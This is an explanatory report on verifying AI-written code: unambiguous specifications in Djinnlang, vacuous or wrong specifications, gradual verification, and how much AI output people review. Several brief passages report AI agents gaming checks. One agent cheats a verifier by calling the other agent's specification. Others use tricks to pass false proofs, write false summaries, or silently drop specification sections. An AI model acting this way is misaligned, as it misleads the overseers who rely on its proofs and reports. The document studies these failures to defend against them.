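Including the second round, the work cost an estimated $1,026 with Fable 5.1 and $47 with GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough because the two companies' tools record usage differently and the researchers actually paid flat subscriptions. The experiment also doesn't show which model writes faster programs for the same effort, since Fable 5.1 spent about 21 hours on the work and GPT-6 Astra spent 33 minutes. Henniger and colleagues suggest using the quick model while a specification is still changing.

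Their largest program is Djinnlang's own translator, written in Djinnlang itself. Its specification has 4,088 lines. GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof for the translator over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. To start, the researchers had an AI write a temporary translator in Python and checked its output by hand. The finished translator then reproduced its own list of required proofs exactly and verified itself. Failed proofs led the researchers to four mistakes in the specification while they were still drafting it.

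### What stays open and what people must trust

The unambiguity constraint fixes what a program returns but not how long it takes. The same Sudoku specification produced one solver that took 0.13 seconds and another that took 48 seconds. An attacker could exploit this by sending a website inputs that a verified program handles very slowly. The researchers plan to let people specify limits on running time and to relax the unambiguity constraint for details such as the wording of error messages.

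GPT-6 Astra's first compressor ran out of stack memory and crashed on large files, even though Dafny had accepted its proofs. The proofs established what the compressor would return if it finished, but not how much memory it would need.

Timing can also reveal secrets. If a program takes slightly longer when part of a password or encryption key is right, an attacker may be able to work out the rest by measuring the delay. Djinnlang deliberately leaves details such as timing out of the specification, so it is unsuitable for code where they matter.

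Djinnlang also cannot describe several things happening at once. It could describe the calculation behind the shop's rule that refunds never exceed the payment, but not two staff members refunding the same order at the same time.

The model may fail to find a proof. This could be because the specification is contradictory, the proof is hard, or the model isn't good enough, and the person can't tell which. Henniger and colleagues did not run into this with their four programs, but four is a small sample, and they chose the programs themselves.

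Finally, people have to trust the translator, Dafny, the two programs Dafny relies on to check proofs, and the unverified code that connects the result to the outside world. A bug in any of these could let wrong code through. People must also trust the helper definitions that a specification uses, such as `sum` in the example above. If `sum` left out the last item, the verifier would check the split against the wrong total.

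### Whether a specification this detailed is just code

In Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), Gabriella Gonzalez objects that a document precise enough to generate working software reliably has to become code or something very like it. The main example is Symphony, OpenAI's program for managing coding agents, which the company invited people to rebuild from its specification. The specification contains lists of database fields, formulas for delays and whole passages of pseudocode. It is a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation, yet when Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from it, the result had several bugs and made no progress on a simple task.

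Gonzalez also points to YAML, a common format for configuration files. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a set of tests, but most programs that read it still don't fully follow the specification. Both examples involve prose that people or agents implemented without proofs, so they show that detailed prose is unreliable but are weaker evidence about formal specifications. Gonzalez quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued that mathematics advanced once people replaced words with symbols. That argument also supports writing specifications in a formal language.

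Djinnlang's figures are a fairer test of the objection, and they partly support it. The Sudoku specification has 70 lines, and its implementations have 76 to 448. The LZ77 specification has 81 lines, more than the 72 in its shortest implementation. The translator's specification is 87% as long as its code. It contains deliberate repetition, and much of it concerns error messages and the order of operations, which a person has to decide one by one in any language. For software like that, writing a complete specification may save little work over writing the code.

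However, length is a poor measure of whether a specification and a program are the same thing. Wayne's distinction between a specification and any one program that satisfies it still holds when the specification must be unambiguous, because the method remains open. The Sudoku specification defines a correct solution without describing how to search for one, and a person can check the specification against the rules of Sudoku without understanding any of the solvers.

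*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* predicts that specifications will be much shorter than code mainly where speed matters, because much of the complexity in code comes from making it fast. The experiment supports this. In every case the round of optimisation lengthened the code while the specification stayed the same, and the virtual machine from Fable 5.1 grew from 257 lines to 1,440.

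The essay differs from Henniger and colleagues on how much to leave open. An SQL query that doesn't specify an order lets the database return results in whichever order is convenient, and the essay treats this freedom as useful. By the essay's test, a specification is good if a company would accept any program that met it, even one written by the company's biggest competitor. With such a specification, programmers could discard the code and regenerate it whenever a better version became possible, much as they save their SQL queries but not the database's plans for running them.

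The penny split shows a risk in that freedom. Suppose the owner doesn't care which item gets the extra penny, the current program gives it to the first item, and a customer returns that item for 334 pence. An agent then regenerates the code, and the new program gives the extra penny to the last item. When the customer returns the other two, they receive 333 and 334 pence, for a total of 1,001. Each program meets the looser specification, but together they refund more than the customer paid. The essay accepts that some specifications should allow only one result, for example so that scientists can reproduce an analysis. Refunds that may happen months apart also need that kind of specification.

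### Software that nobody can fully specify

A complete specification requires people to agree on what the software should do. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, published by Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, Mike Dodds argues that such agreement is rare outside a few areas. Programmers have verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems because fairly simple mathematics can define what these should do. Dodds thinks that verifying more of them would be expensive but not difficult. But he doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent specification for a web browser or a word processor.

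Even PDF, which has a carefully maintained standard, proved too hard to specify completely. When a PDF file won't open, people blame the program, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not classify most files as clearly good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification still differed from what PDF readers do and did not establish what they should do.

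Most of Dodds's clients have too many partial specifications. These may be two slides or 7,000 pages long, and they often contradict the software. When Dodds asks whether the software should allow some unusual behaviour, clients say they have never thought about it. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, he expects people to verify the well-understood kinds of software quickly and then get stuck deciding what the rest should do.

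*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* is more hopeful, arguing that most specifications describe the internal parts of a larger system, and that a proof about the whole system will reliably expose mistakes in those specifications. But such a proof needs a specification of the whole system, and Dodds thinks most systems lack one. A team can avoid the problem by choosing a small part with a clear boundary and a rule that rarely changes. The penny split is such a part, while the layout of the refund page is more like the web browser.

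### Proofs of too little

Even where a good specification is possible, an AI model may write one that requires almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on short programming exercises. On one set of exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification.

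The method explains much of this. The example the model had to imitate contained a few tests but no postcondition, and Dafny assumed the tests would pass instead of proving it. So for most programs, Dafny had confirmed basic properties, such as that the program would finish, but nothing general about its results. Some programs outside the 1.9% may still have had useful specifications, since a postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate document.

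Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Still, 11.5% of its fully verified programs on one set of exercises and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Possible causes include faulty specifications, errors in the tests, and errors in translating the programs from Dafny.

A more direct check is to run the specification on known correct and incorrect outputs, much as Lahiri proposes. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check, along with others, to 1,316 programs that had been through verification and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) met every requirement. A program can therefore give the right answers even if its specification would also have allowed wrong ones.

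Their simplest example is a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be 0 or more. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program could return 0 and still meet the specification. The unambiguity constraint would reject this specification because it allows both 0 and 7 for the same list. But the constraint would accept a specification that asked for the smallest number, since that also allows exactly one answer for any non-empty list. The constraint can establish that a specification leaves no choice about the output, but not that the output is the intended one.

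### The flaws in libcrux

The cryptographic library libcrux shows how a wrong specification can survive in software that people consider verified. Its developer, Cryspen, has verified parts of it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Four were in the verified specification and proof code. The other nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal.

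One of the four concerned ML-KEM, an encryption standard. Its decompression step multiplies a number, divides the result and rounds it. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that the specification used a rounding constant that belonged to a different function. In one setting, the specification turned 0 into 832, when the standard requires 0. The code had the right constant, so it did not match its specification.

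A proof that they matched should have failed, but the build settings made the verifier accept it without checking. The same happened with a false statement elsewhere in the library that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single binary digit. Verifying some modules took so long that the default settings skipped them, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that ever turned the checks on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module with the false statement as fully verified.

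Cryspen published its own account, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), on the same day as Symbolic Software's post. Bhargavan writes that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code, and that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, which the company documents. He adds that Cryspen re-verifies all code before accepting a change, which is hard to reconcile with the settings that Symbolic Software describes. He also reports that in nine years of use, HACL*, an older library he worked on, twice turned out to have mistakes in the specifications behind its proofs. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen fixed two of the flaws in unverified code in March 2026.

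The two sides disagree about how Cryspen presented its work, but the technical lesson doesn't depend on who is right. Djinnlang's checking program would have caught some of these problems because it runs every proof and searches for ways around them. But requiring an unambiguous specification would not have been enough to catch the wrong rounding constant. The faulty formula gives exactly one output for every input, so an AI model working from it could have written wrong code and proved that the code matched the formula.

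### Finding weak and wrong specifications

Deliberately breaking the code can reveal a weak specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that makes small changes to a verified program, such as deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "greater than", and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be too weak to distinguish it from the original.

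They tried this on 794 Dafny programs. On average, the specifications caught 82% of the altered versions on which the verifier reached a verdict. The researchers then examined 284 uncaught versions from 24 files by hand, which took one person eight hours, and found five weak specifications. One was for a function that adds a value to a search tree, a sorted data structure. The specification required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a function that did nothing would have passed. Another, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, allowed an empty result, the same weakness Lahiri describes.

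The method produces many false alarms. In 157 of the 284 cases, the altered program behaved exactly like the original, so the specification correctly accepted it. Amaral and colleagues recommend checking each new part as a team writes it, when there are fewer cases to examine.

Like Lahiri's completeness measure, *SpecRL* (2026) alters the outputs instead of the code. It uses an AI model to suggest plausible wrong outputs, such as numbers that are off by one. Whether a specification scores high depends on which kinds of mistakes the test includes. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) compared programs altered by an AI with programs altered by fixed rules. In some comparisons, about a fifth of the specifications that looked complete when tested with one kind were incomplete when tested with the other.

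These methods find specifications that allow too much. Finding one that requires the wrong thing means comparing it with what people wanted. Wang and Sun have an AI model break the finished specification into clauses, which their system compares with the original request. When success included passing this check, their full system succeeded on 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7% of the tasks in three test sets, compared with 5.5%, 44.3% and 6.5% for a simpler method. The check rejects specifications that have lost the content of the request, but an AI's judgement may miss subtler errors. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark called Verus-SpecGym, in which running specifications on examples revealed mistakes that an AI judge had overlooked.

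Another option is to have two agents interpret the same rules independently. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent writes a formal specification of who is eligible for something and another writes the code. If the verifier finds that they match, the two agents have probably read the rules in the same way. The second agent can cheat by having its code call the first agent's specification, which makes the proof succeed without a second reading. The researchers discard cases where they find such a call. As with tests written in a separate session, this check can miss a misreading that both agents share.

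For a small part, the owner can put a few known answers into the specification. If the libcrux specification had also required that 0 decompress to 0, it would have contradicted the wrong formula, and no existence proof could have succeeded. For the penny split, the owner could add that splitting 1,000 pence among three items gives 334, 333 and 333. If an agent then drafted the rule with the smaller shares first, the verifier would reject the specification before anybody relied on the code.

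## Joining specified parts to open ones

The refund calculation is small enough to specify completely, unlike the page where staff use it. The hybrid that von Hippel and colleagues propose therefore suits the shop. It combines fully specified card handling with an interface left to the AI. They warn that the interface can itself be a security problem, and point out that attackers usually combine several unintended behaviours that each look harmless alone.

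A hybrid is useful only if the proof about the specified part still holds when unproved code uses it. A proof about a function assumes that the function's precondition is true. When a verifier checks a whole program, it proves that every caller meets that precondition. If an agent has written the refund page without a specification, nobody has proved that the page meets the precondition, and it could request a refund of any amount.

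### Conditions with an unknown part

Gradual verification proves what it can in advance and checks the rest while the program runs. *Gradual Program Verification* (Bader, Aldrich and Tanter, 2018) illustrates this with a bank account. The withdrawal function has the precondition that the balance covers the amount, and the postcondition that the new balance is at least 0. A program starts with a balance of 100, withdraws 30 and then withdraws 40.

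The program is correct, but an ordinary verifier rejects it. The verifier relies on the function's contract, so after the first withdrawal it can conclude only that the balance is at least 0, which doesn't establish that it covers another 40. The programmer could write a stronger postcondition. With gradual verification, they can instead add an unknown part, written "?":

balance ≥ 0 ∧ ?

Let K be the known part of a condition and N be what the next step requires. The verifier accepts the step if K and N can both be true at once. If K doesn't imply N, the verifier also inserts a check that tests N when the program reaches that point. The table shows what happens after the first withdrawal leaves a balance of 70.

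| Next step | Before the program runs | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw 40 | Accepted, since a balance of at least 0 could also be at least 40 | The check passes |
| Withdraw 80 | Accepted, since the balance could be at least 80 | The check fails and the program stops |
| Assert that the balance is below 0 | Rejected, since this contradicts the known part | The program never runs |

If the programmer had written only "?", the verifier would have accepted the last step too, and the program would have stopped there. So even a partial condition can expose some mistakes before anyone runs the code.

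The verifier also leaves out checks whose results it can work out in advance. Suppose a function needs the amount to be positive and the balance to cover it. If its precondition is "?", the program checks both when the function starts. If the precondition includes one of them, the program checks only the other. The program must be able to compute any condition it checks, so these contracts can compare two amounts but cannot require that a member of staff has understood a page.

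### The gradual guarantee

Bader and colleagues prove a property called the gradual guarantee. If a program passes verification and someone makes its contracts less precise without changing the code, the program still passes and still takes every step it took before. Conversely, if a program fails a check while running, more precise contracts can only make the failure appear earlier, perhaps before the program runs.

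A team can therefore add correct conditions in any order, and working code will not fail merely because its specification is unfinished. An incorrect condition can still cause a failure. The guarantee applies to different sets of contracts for the same code, so it helps less with AI-written code than it may seem. If an agent rewrites the refund page, the guarantee doesn't imply that the new page will work.

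Another property, soundness, protects against a bad page. In a sound system, the program either meets the specified function's precondition or stops before the function does anything. The proof about the function then holds whatever the page does, but the page's refund request may fail.

### What the checks cost

*Gradual C0* (DiVincenzo, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) presents a gradual verifier for a simplified version of C used in teaching. In one example, a program adds an item to the end of a list and must never create a loop in it. A conventional proof needs 27 lines of hints for the verifier, compared with 18 lines for the program and the conditions the programmer cares about. With Gradual C0, the programmer can replace the hints with a "?" and let the program check the list as it runs. Each check goes through the whole list, so checking takes longer as the list grows.

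The tests of Gradual C0's run-time overhead covered four data structures, including a linked list and a balanced search tree. They used a complete specification for each one and thousands of partial versions generated from these specifications. Gradual C0 reduced the overhead by an average of 11.5% to 34.4%, depending on the data structure and workload, compared with checking every condition while the program ran. Some partial versions did much worse, and the slowest took 603% longer than it did with every condition checked. These outliers had less than 20% of the specification in place.

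Adding to a specification can make a program slower at first. A new condition that the verifier can't yet prove becomes another run-time check, and checking a whole tree at every insertion is slow. On average, programs verified with Gradual C0 began to run much faster than fully checked ones once about half the specification was in place. A completely proved program had no overhead. DiVincenzo and colleagues recommend fully specifying the code that runs most often, in chunks large enough to prove, and putting the boundaries with unproved code where the program rarely crosses them.

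These figures come from small programs and were measured against an unoptimised full-checking version. The checking time hardly matters for the shop, because a refund needs only a few comparisons and the payment company takes far longer to respond.

Gradual verification is still at the research stage. *Sound Gradual Verification with Symbolic Execution* (2023) proves that the method behind Gradual C0 is sound, but does not prove that it satisfies the gradual guarantee. All the partial specifications that DiVincenzo and colleagues tried passed, as the guarantee would predict. In 2023, nobody had implemented the method for programs that do several things at once, or for conditions about every member of a collection, such as "no refund on this order is negative". Aldrich (2025), one of the inventors of gradual verification, still called Gradual C0 a prototype in a conference talk. There appears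 to be no published test of gradual verification on AI-written code, but a programmer can apply the same principle by writing the boundary check by hand.

### A refund that the core refuses

Suppose a team specifies the code that approves refunds and lets an agent write the page freely. The specified part, or core, could contain this function:

```python
def refund(order_id, amount):
    order = load_order(order_id)
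    if amount <= 0 or order.refunded + amount > order.paid:
        return REFUSED
    order.refunded += amount
    save(order)
    return ACCEPTED
```

A customer paid 8,000 pence for an order and has already been refunded 5,000. Because of a bug, the page requests a refund of another 4,000. The core rejects the request because refunds would total 9,000, more than the customer paid. It would have accepted any amount up to 3,000.

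The total refunded on an order can never exceed the amount paid, however many requests the page sends and whatever amounts they contain. A new order has no refunds, so the total starts at 0. The core accepts a request only if the new total would be at most the amount paid, and a refused request changes nothing.

That argument depends on how the team connects the core to the rest of the shop. The core has to look up the earlier refunds itself. If it used a figure from the page, an incorrect figure of 0 could lead it to approve the 4,000, since 0 + 4,000 is less than 8,000.

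The core also has to finish one request before it starts another on the same order. Suppose two staff members each request a refund of 2,000 at the same moment. If the core reads the old total of 5,000 for both requests, it computes a new total of 7,000 each time and approves both. The shop then refunds 4,000 when only 3,000 remained. The database can prevent this by locking the order until the core has saved the new total.

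Finally, the page must have no other way to issue a refund. An agent might write a page that calls a helper module, which changes the database directly. Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)*, the documentation for a tool that proves properties of web applications, includes a rule against this. The rule checks every chain of modules that starts from the page, however long, and reports any that reaches the database. Midspiral proved that this search is correct, but a separate, unproved program supplies the list of which module uses which.

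When the core refuses a request, the mistake may be in the core's own specification. DiVincenzo and colleagues found such a mistake while working on their search tree. They had proved a helper function correct but left the contract of the function that called it as "?". When they ran the program, the helper's precondition failed, and they realised that it was too narrow. Had they tried to prove everything first, they would have found this only after much more work on the caller. Similarly, if somebody wrote `>=` instead of `>` in the shop's check, the core would refuse to refund the last penny of any order.

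### A refund that goes to the wrong customer

Suppose two customers, Ana and Ben, have each paid 8,000 pence and been refunded 5,000. Ana phones to ask for another 2,000. The assistant searches for Ana's order, but a bug makes the page display Ben's order under Ana's name. When the assistant clicks the button, the page sends Ben's order number and 2,000 as the amount to the core.

The core adds 5,000 and 2,000, gets 7,000, and accepts. Ben receives a refund that Ana asked for. The core has still met its specification, which limits how much money goes back on an order but doesn't cover whether the assistant chose the right order. The assistant has also read Ben's purchases and address, which is a privacy problem even if nobody clicks the button.

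Access rules prevent only some of these errors. On a page for customers, the core could release Ben's order only to someone logged in as Ben. But staff may open any order, so an access rule would not stop the assistant's page.

The team could require the assistant to type Ana's postcode and have the core compare it with the address on the order. This would stop the refund to Ben unless the two had the same postcode. The check would not help if the agent later made the page fill in the postcode automatically, since the page would take it from Ben's order. A safer option is for the core, instead of the page, to display the final confirmation, with the customer's name, the order number and the amount. The team would then have to specify that confirmation as carefully as the refund rule, and the assistant would still have to read it.

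The page can also mislead people even when the core works correctly. It might display "Refund sent" when the core has rejected the refund, and the assistant would then tell Ana to expect money that never arrives. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* points out that AI-written code can satisfy every safety condition people specified and still be dangerous in a way they didn't specify. To find missing conditions, the owner can ask what a person will do after reading the page, and what would happen if the page were wrong.

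### Proved cores in working software

Midspiral has built several web applications with a proved core and an unproved interface. An AI agent writes the code, the formal conditions and the proofs. One application lets people book places in time slots. Its central rule, which resembles the refund limit, is that a slot's confirmed bookings never exceed its capacity. The documentation lists what users still have to trust, including logins, the interface, the database connection, emails, and the dates and times on the page. A booking could therefore be valid but appear under the wrong date, much as Ben's order appeared under Ana's name.

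Proofs can also uncover assumptions that the surrounding code has to respect. Midspiral examined Rallly, an existing application for choosing meeting times, which ranks each option by a score:

score = (yes votes + "if need be" votes) × 1,000 + yes votes

The last term is supposed to break ties in favour of options with more "yes" votes, but it fails once an option has 1,000 of them. An option with 1,000 "yes" votes scores 1,001,000, and so does one with no "yes" votes and 1,001 "if need be" votes. The proof that different results get different scores therefore holds only if there are fewer than 1,000 "yes" votes. Few meetings get that many, but the proof no longer applies if the unproved part of the application allows an option to reach 1,000.

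A run-time check would detect this, but LemmaScript does not yet generate such checks around its proved cores. Its developers list them as future work in their Manifund funding application, *making sure that the code ai pushes to the internet is safe*. For now, programmers have to write the boundary checks themselves.

Emergence AI's *VCG* describes an agent that also proves programs part by part. It turns a request into a Python package, with a proof for each verified component. The company reports that 94.4% of the agent's programs were correct on a set of short exercises. Results on such exercises are weak evidence of whether the components of a large application work together.

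Amazon used tests to connect proved and unproved code in Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to a set of slides (CHESS, 2026), the developers wrote a simple working model and proved properties of it. They then wrote a faster version for customers, gave both versions the same random inputs and compared the results. Property-based tests covered the parts the model left out. Nobody proved anything about the faster version, so an error could go unnoticed if the random inputs don't include a case where the two versions differ. The shop could use the same method for its refund calculation, testing a fast version written by an agent against a slow, proved one.

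### Sketching

In sketching, a person writes the program's outline and leaves gaps, called holes, in the code, whereas in gradual verification the gaps are in the conditions. Armando Solar-Lezama described the best-known sketching system, Sketch, in a 2008 doctoral thesis. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas* (2025) explains that a solver proposes ways to fill the holes, and each failed attempt provides a counterexample that guides the next.

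Suppose the owner's programmer writes the refund function but leaves a hole where the comparison belongs:

```python
if order.refunded + amount ?? order.paid:
    return REFUSED
```

The specification requires the function to refuse a positive amount exactly when the refunds would exceed the payment. The solver may choose between `<`, `>=` and `>`, and the search could run as follows:

1. The solver tries `<`. The checker finds that the function would accept a refund of 4,000 on the order with 3,000 left.
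2. The solver looks for an operator that refuses this request and tries `>=`. The checker finds that the function would now refuse a refund of exactly 3,000.
3. Only `>` gives the right answer in both cases. The checker finds no counterexample, so the solver fills the hole with it.

The person has specified the design down to individual lines and delegated one small choice. The solver tests the completed function against the specification, so the join between the outline and the filled hole needs no separate run-time check. The method works only when there are few enough possibilities to search.

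An AI model can fill much larger holes, and recent systems differ in how strictly they hold the model to the outline. *Sketch-and-Verify* (2026) gives a model a Python sketch and tells it to replace every "??" without changing the algorithm, loops or data structures. On every third attempt, it requests a different but still correct completion to add variety. However, a model can fail to follow a written instruction, as the complaints about broken constraints show.

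In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the model returns only the text for each hole, and a program inserts it into a fixed file, so the model can't edit the specification. The program also looks for known tricks that would get a false proof past the verifier. Djinnlang protects its specifications in much the same way. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) constrains the model earlier, while it is writing. Each hole accepts only certain kinds of expression, and the system blocks any token that would not fit. The model can still choose the wrong expression of an allowed kind.

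### Refinement

Refinement starts with a loose specification and makes it more precise one step at a time. As Henniger and colleagues describe it, the refinement calculus treats specifications and programs as points in a single ordering, with people working from one to the next by hand. This idea is also older than coding agents, since the second edition of Carroll Morgan's textbook on it appeared in 1994. Each step narrows the set of programs that satisfy the specification:

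P(S₀) ⊇ P(S₁) ⊇ P(S₂) ⊇ …

A person can stop specifying each part of the program at a different step and let an agent do the rest. For the voucher refund, S₀ might require the card and voucher amounts to add up to the price of the returned item. S₁ could add that neither amount is negative, and S₂ that the refund is split between card and voucher in the same proportions as the original payment. For the refund email's wording, the owner might stop after requiring it to include the right amount.

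At the boundary, other parts can rely on the looser specification. Suppose the accountant's report needs only the guarantee in S₀, that the two amounts add up to the price. A proof that the report is correct remains valid when the owner moves to S₂, because every program that satisfies S₂ also satisfies S₀. The proof may stop being valid if a later change allows a refund to include the delivery charge, because the new specification no longer refines S₀.

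Refinement avoids run-time checks if somebody proves every step, including the agent's last step from specification to code. If the agent writes that code without a proof, the team still has to test it or check it at the boundary.

### Planned freedom in Djinnlang

Djinnlang's unambiguity constraint leaves little room for a hybrid. Henniger and colleagues plan to keep it as the default, but they are considering exceptions for the wording of error messages and even for the choice between library functions that do the same job. They would start with procedures, the parts of a Djinnlang program that act on the outside world in a fixed order. A procedure could call a function that the AI had written freely. Exceptions in the rest of the language might follow.

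The shop's core could have fixed rules for when to refuse a refund and let the AI decide how to explain the refusal. But the page should not depend on the wording. If it searched the message for "refused" and the AI later changed that word to "not possible", the page might report a successful refund. The core should return a result in a fixed format for the page to act on, along with the message for people to read.

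Henniger and colleagues also want to let people specify rules about the sequence of events in a procedure, such as closing every file the program opens or sending nothing over the network after reading a password. If such rules also applied to the freely written functions, a team could restrict what those functions do without specifying everything they return. For example, the shop could let an agent write the refund page freely but forbid the page from sending customer data anywhere except to the core.

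## Choosing how much of the result to read

When the agent reports that the refund feature is finished, the owner has to decide what to look at. Any approvals before coding covered only documents, which the agent may not have followed. The table lists five things a person can inspect, starting from the outside of the program.

| What to inspect | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
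| Acceptance criteria, tried in the running software | A missing or wrong feature, such as an assistant who can refund €150 | Anything nobody tried, and faults that don't show on the page |
| Tests and their expected results | Wrong results for the inputs tried, and a misread voucher rule | Other inputs, or a misreading if nobody looks at the expected results |
| The agent's summary | Choices the agent reports making on its own | False claims and omissions |
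| The design, meaning the parts and their connections | A page that writes directly to the database | A wrong comparison inside a function |
| The changed lines | `>=` where the code needs `>`, or a change nobody asked for | Faults in older code that the new lines rely on |

Which of these works best depends on the fault. If the page shows Ben's order under Ana's name, an assistant who tries it with two test customers will notice at once, while a programmer might need an hour to find the cause in the code. But if the core doesn't lock an order while it calculates a refund, one person trying the page will never see anything wrong, and a test that sends one request at a time won't reveal the fault. A programmer who reads that function and knows about the danger can see within a minute that the lock is missing.

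The summary is the quickest to read and the least reliable. Developers often complained of false reports in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how such an error could spread. If an AI links a change to the wrong bug report and the developer approves the description unchecked, later tools will analyse the change against the wrong problem and may pick reviewers with the wrong expertise. A summary is still useful as a list of places to look. The owner can ask the agent to name the test or file that supports each claim, then check a few of the claims.

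### Shapiro's levels

In January 2026 Dan Shapiro, who runs the company Glowforge, proposed a scale for AI-assisted programming modelled on the levels of driving automation. Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, summarises it, counting from zero:

| Level | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Accepts completions or copies snippets from a chatbot |
| 1 | Coding intern | Gives the AI unimportant pieces and reviews them fully |
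| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the AI and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Works as a full-time reviewer of mostly AI-written code |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans while agents do the rest |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications to a process that nobody looks inside |

According to Zero Shot Press' *The Software Factory*, Shapiro places most developers at level 2, while the company StrongDM claims to work at level 5. Willison talked to an unnamed team that fits the top level. Nobody on the team ever looks at the AI's code. Much of the agents' work is testing, simulating related systems and running demonstrations, and the people design the system that does this. Willison found the results very convincing and noted that some members had over 20 years of experience with high-reliability software, but he gave no figures on how often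 the approach fails.

In practice, how much specification to write and how much code to read are separate choices, although this scale makes it look as if people write more as they read less. A vibe coder gives a one-line request and reads none of the code, while a developer at level 2 can start from the same request and read every line. Djinnlang requires a complete specification so that nobody has to read the code, whereas the shop's owner wants the voucher rules specified in detail and their code read in full. The levels also describe a whole way of working, but a single project can use level 5 for its emails and level 3 for its voucher rules.

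### A bank simulation nobody read

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, reports a small experiment in leaving code unread. Farchi, a researcher at IBM, had ChatGPT write a simulation of transfers between six bank accounts. The first version had 106 lines. A second version, which could also schedule transfers for later, had 265. Instead of reading them line by line, Farchi checked:

- the specification, written in prose with some mathematics, after ChatGPT had searched it for ambiguities
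- a proof that no transfer changes the total amount of money, because the amount leaving one account equals the amount entering the other
- the results of a run-time check that compared the total before and after every transfer
- a list of situations the simulation had to reach before the rule counted as tested, such as a transfer that fails for lack of funds
- contracts for each operation in Z, a formal notation

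The total stayed the same in every run, and the output looked right from the first attempt. Adding scheduled transfers made the program two and a half times as long, but the proof still applied because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later.

ChatGPT had drafted the contracts, and they had a serious gap. They named the user making a transfer but didn't require that user to own the source account. Farchi found the gap by reading the contracts. The proof could not reveal it, because the total stays the same no matter whose money is transferred.

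The printed specification also doesn't exclude a transfer from an account to itself, although the proof treats the two accounts as different. If a program read both balances before updating either, a transfer of 30 from an account holding 100 to itself would write 70 and then 130, creating money. The run-time check would catch this only if the simulation happened to choose such a transfer, and the list of required situations doesn't include one.

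As the specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or sections. Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026), in *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, had seen the same problem in an earlier simulation whose code they also left unread. Both papers recommend breaking long specifications into modules. The owner could also number the acceptance criteria and try each one, because tests that the agent wrote from an incomplete reading of the specification would pass even with a section missing.

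The earlier paper reports that reviewing the specification before generating any code took about a sixth as long as correcting the program from its results. That comparison favours the review, because the review covered a part the researchers had already built once and learned from. In the bank study, Farchi both wrote the specification and judged whether the output was correct. Farchi states that nothing proved that the code met the specification. Few properties are as easy to check as a constant total. The shop's nearest equivalent is that refunds never exceed payments, and checking this would not reveal a refund to the wrong customer.

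### A parser in a security decision

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a parser whose code he rarely reviews. It breaks bash and PowerShell commands into their parts, and his AI assistant, Netclaw, uses it to decide whether a command matches a pattern the user has already approved. If the parser gets a command wrong, Netclaw may run something the user never allowed. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, and at the time of writing an agent had been extending the parser unattended for about two and a half days.

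Stannard gives three conditions that make this possible:

- The job is narrow. The parser only identifies the structure of a command and makes no judgement about whether it is safe. If a command is too complex to analyse, the parser reports that instead of guessing.
- Checking is cheap. Stannard collected thousands of commands from real use, with the correct analysis of each, and the parser can run through them in under a minute. Every change has to pass the whole collection again.
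- Feedback is fast. He tries each new version in Netclaw and adds any failures to the collection. Working through a batch of failures takes a day or two.

Stannard still checks whether other programmers could use the parser easily and whether Netclaw asks for approval unnecessarily. The second check finds unnecessary requests more readily than wrong approvals, because these requests annoy the user immediately, while a wrongly approved command runs without asking. He looks for both mistakes and reports that new versions sometimes break things, but doesn't say how many commands Netclaw has wrongly approved.

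He calls the parser a rare exception and advises developers to read most AI-written code so that they understand what it does. He writes that applications for end users involve personal data, secrets and connections to other systems, which take a lot of effort to verify. The shop's refund page does not meet his conditions, but the refund calculation meets them fairly well because it is narrow and a computer can test thousands of orders in seconds.

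### Explanations linked to the code

Somebody who can't read code might still be able to check an accurate description of it. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, built a tool for this, published in July 2026. The name refers to literate programming, Donald Knuth's idea of weaving a program together with an explanation for human readers. The tool works as follows:

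1. An AI model writes a Python program from the user's request.
2. The tool translates the program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the conditions and calculations in the code appear in the text. A model words only the parts that would otherwise be unreadable, such as calls to code libraries.
3. The tool links each part of the request to the lines that carry it out, and a model looks for mismatches, such as a missing step or a choice the request left open.
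4. The user sees the doubtful lines with a question about each, and can accept the suggested correction, keep the line or comment.
5. The model corrects the program, and the tool updates the description.
6. Once the user is satisfied, a model checks the library calls, and another program searches for inputs that break any condition the user has confirmed.

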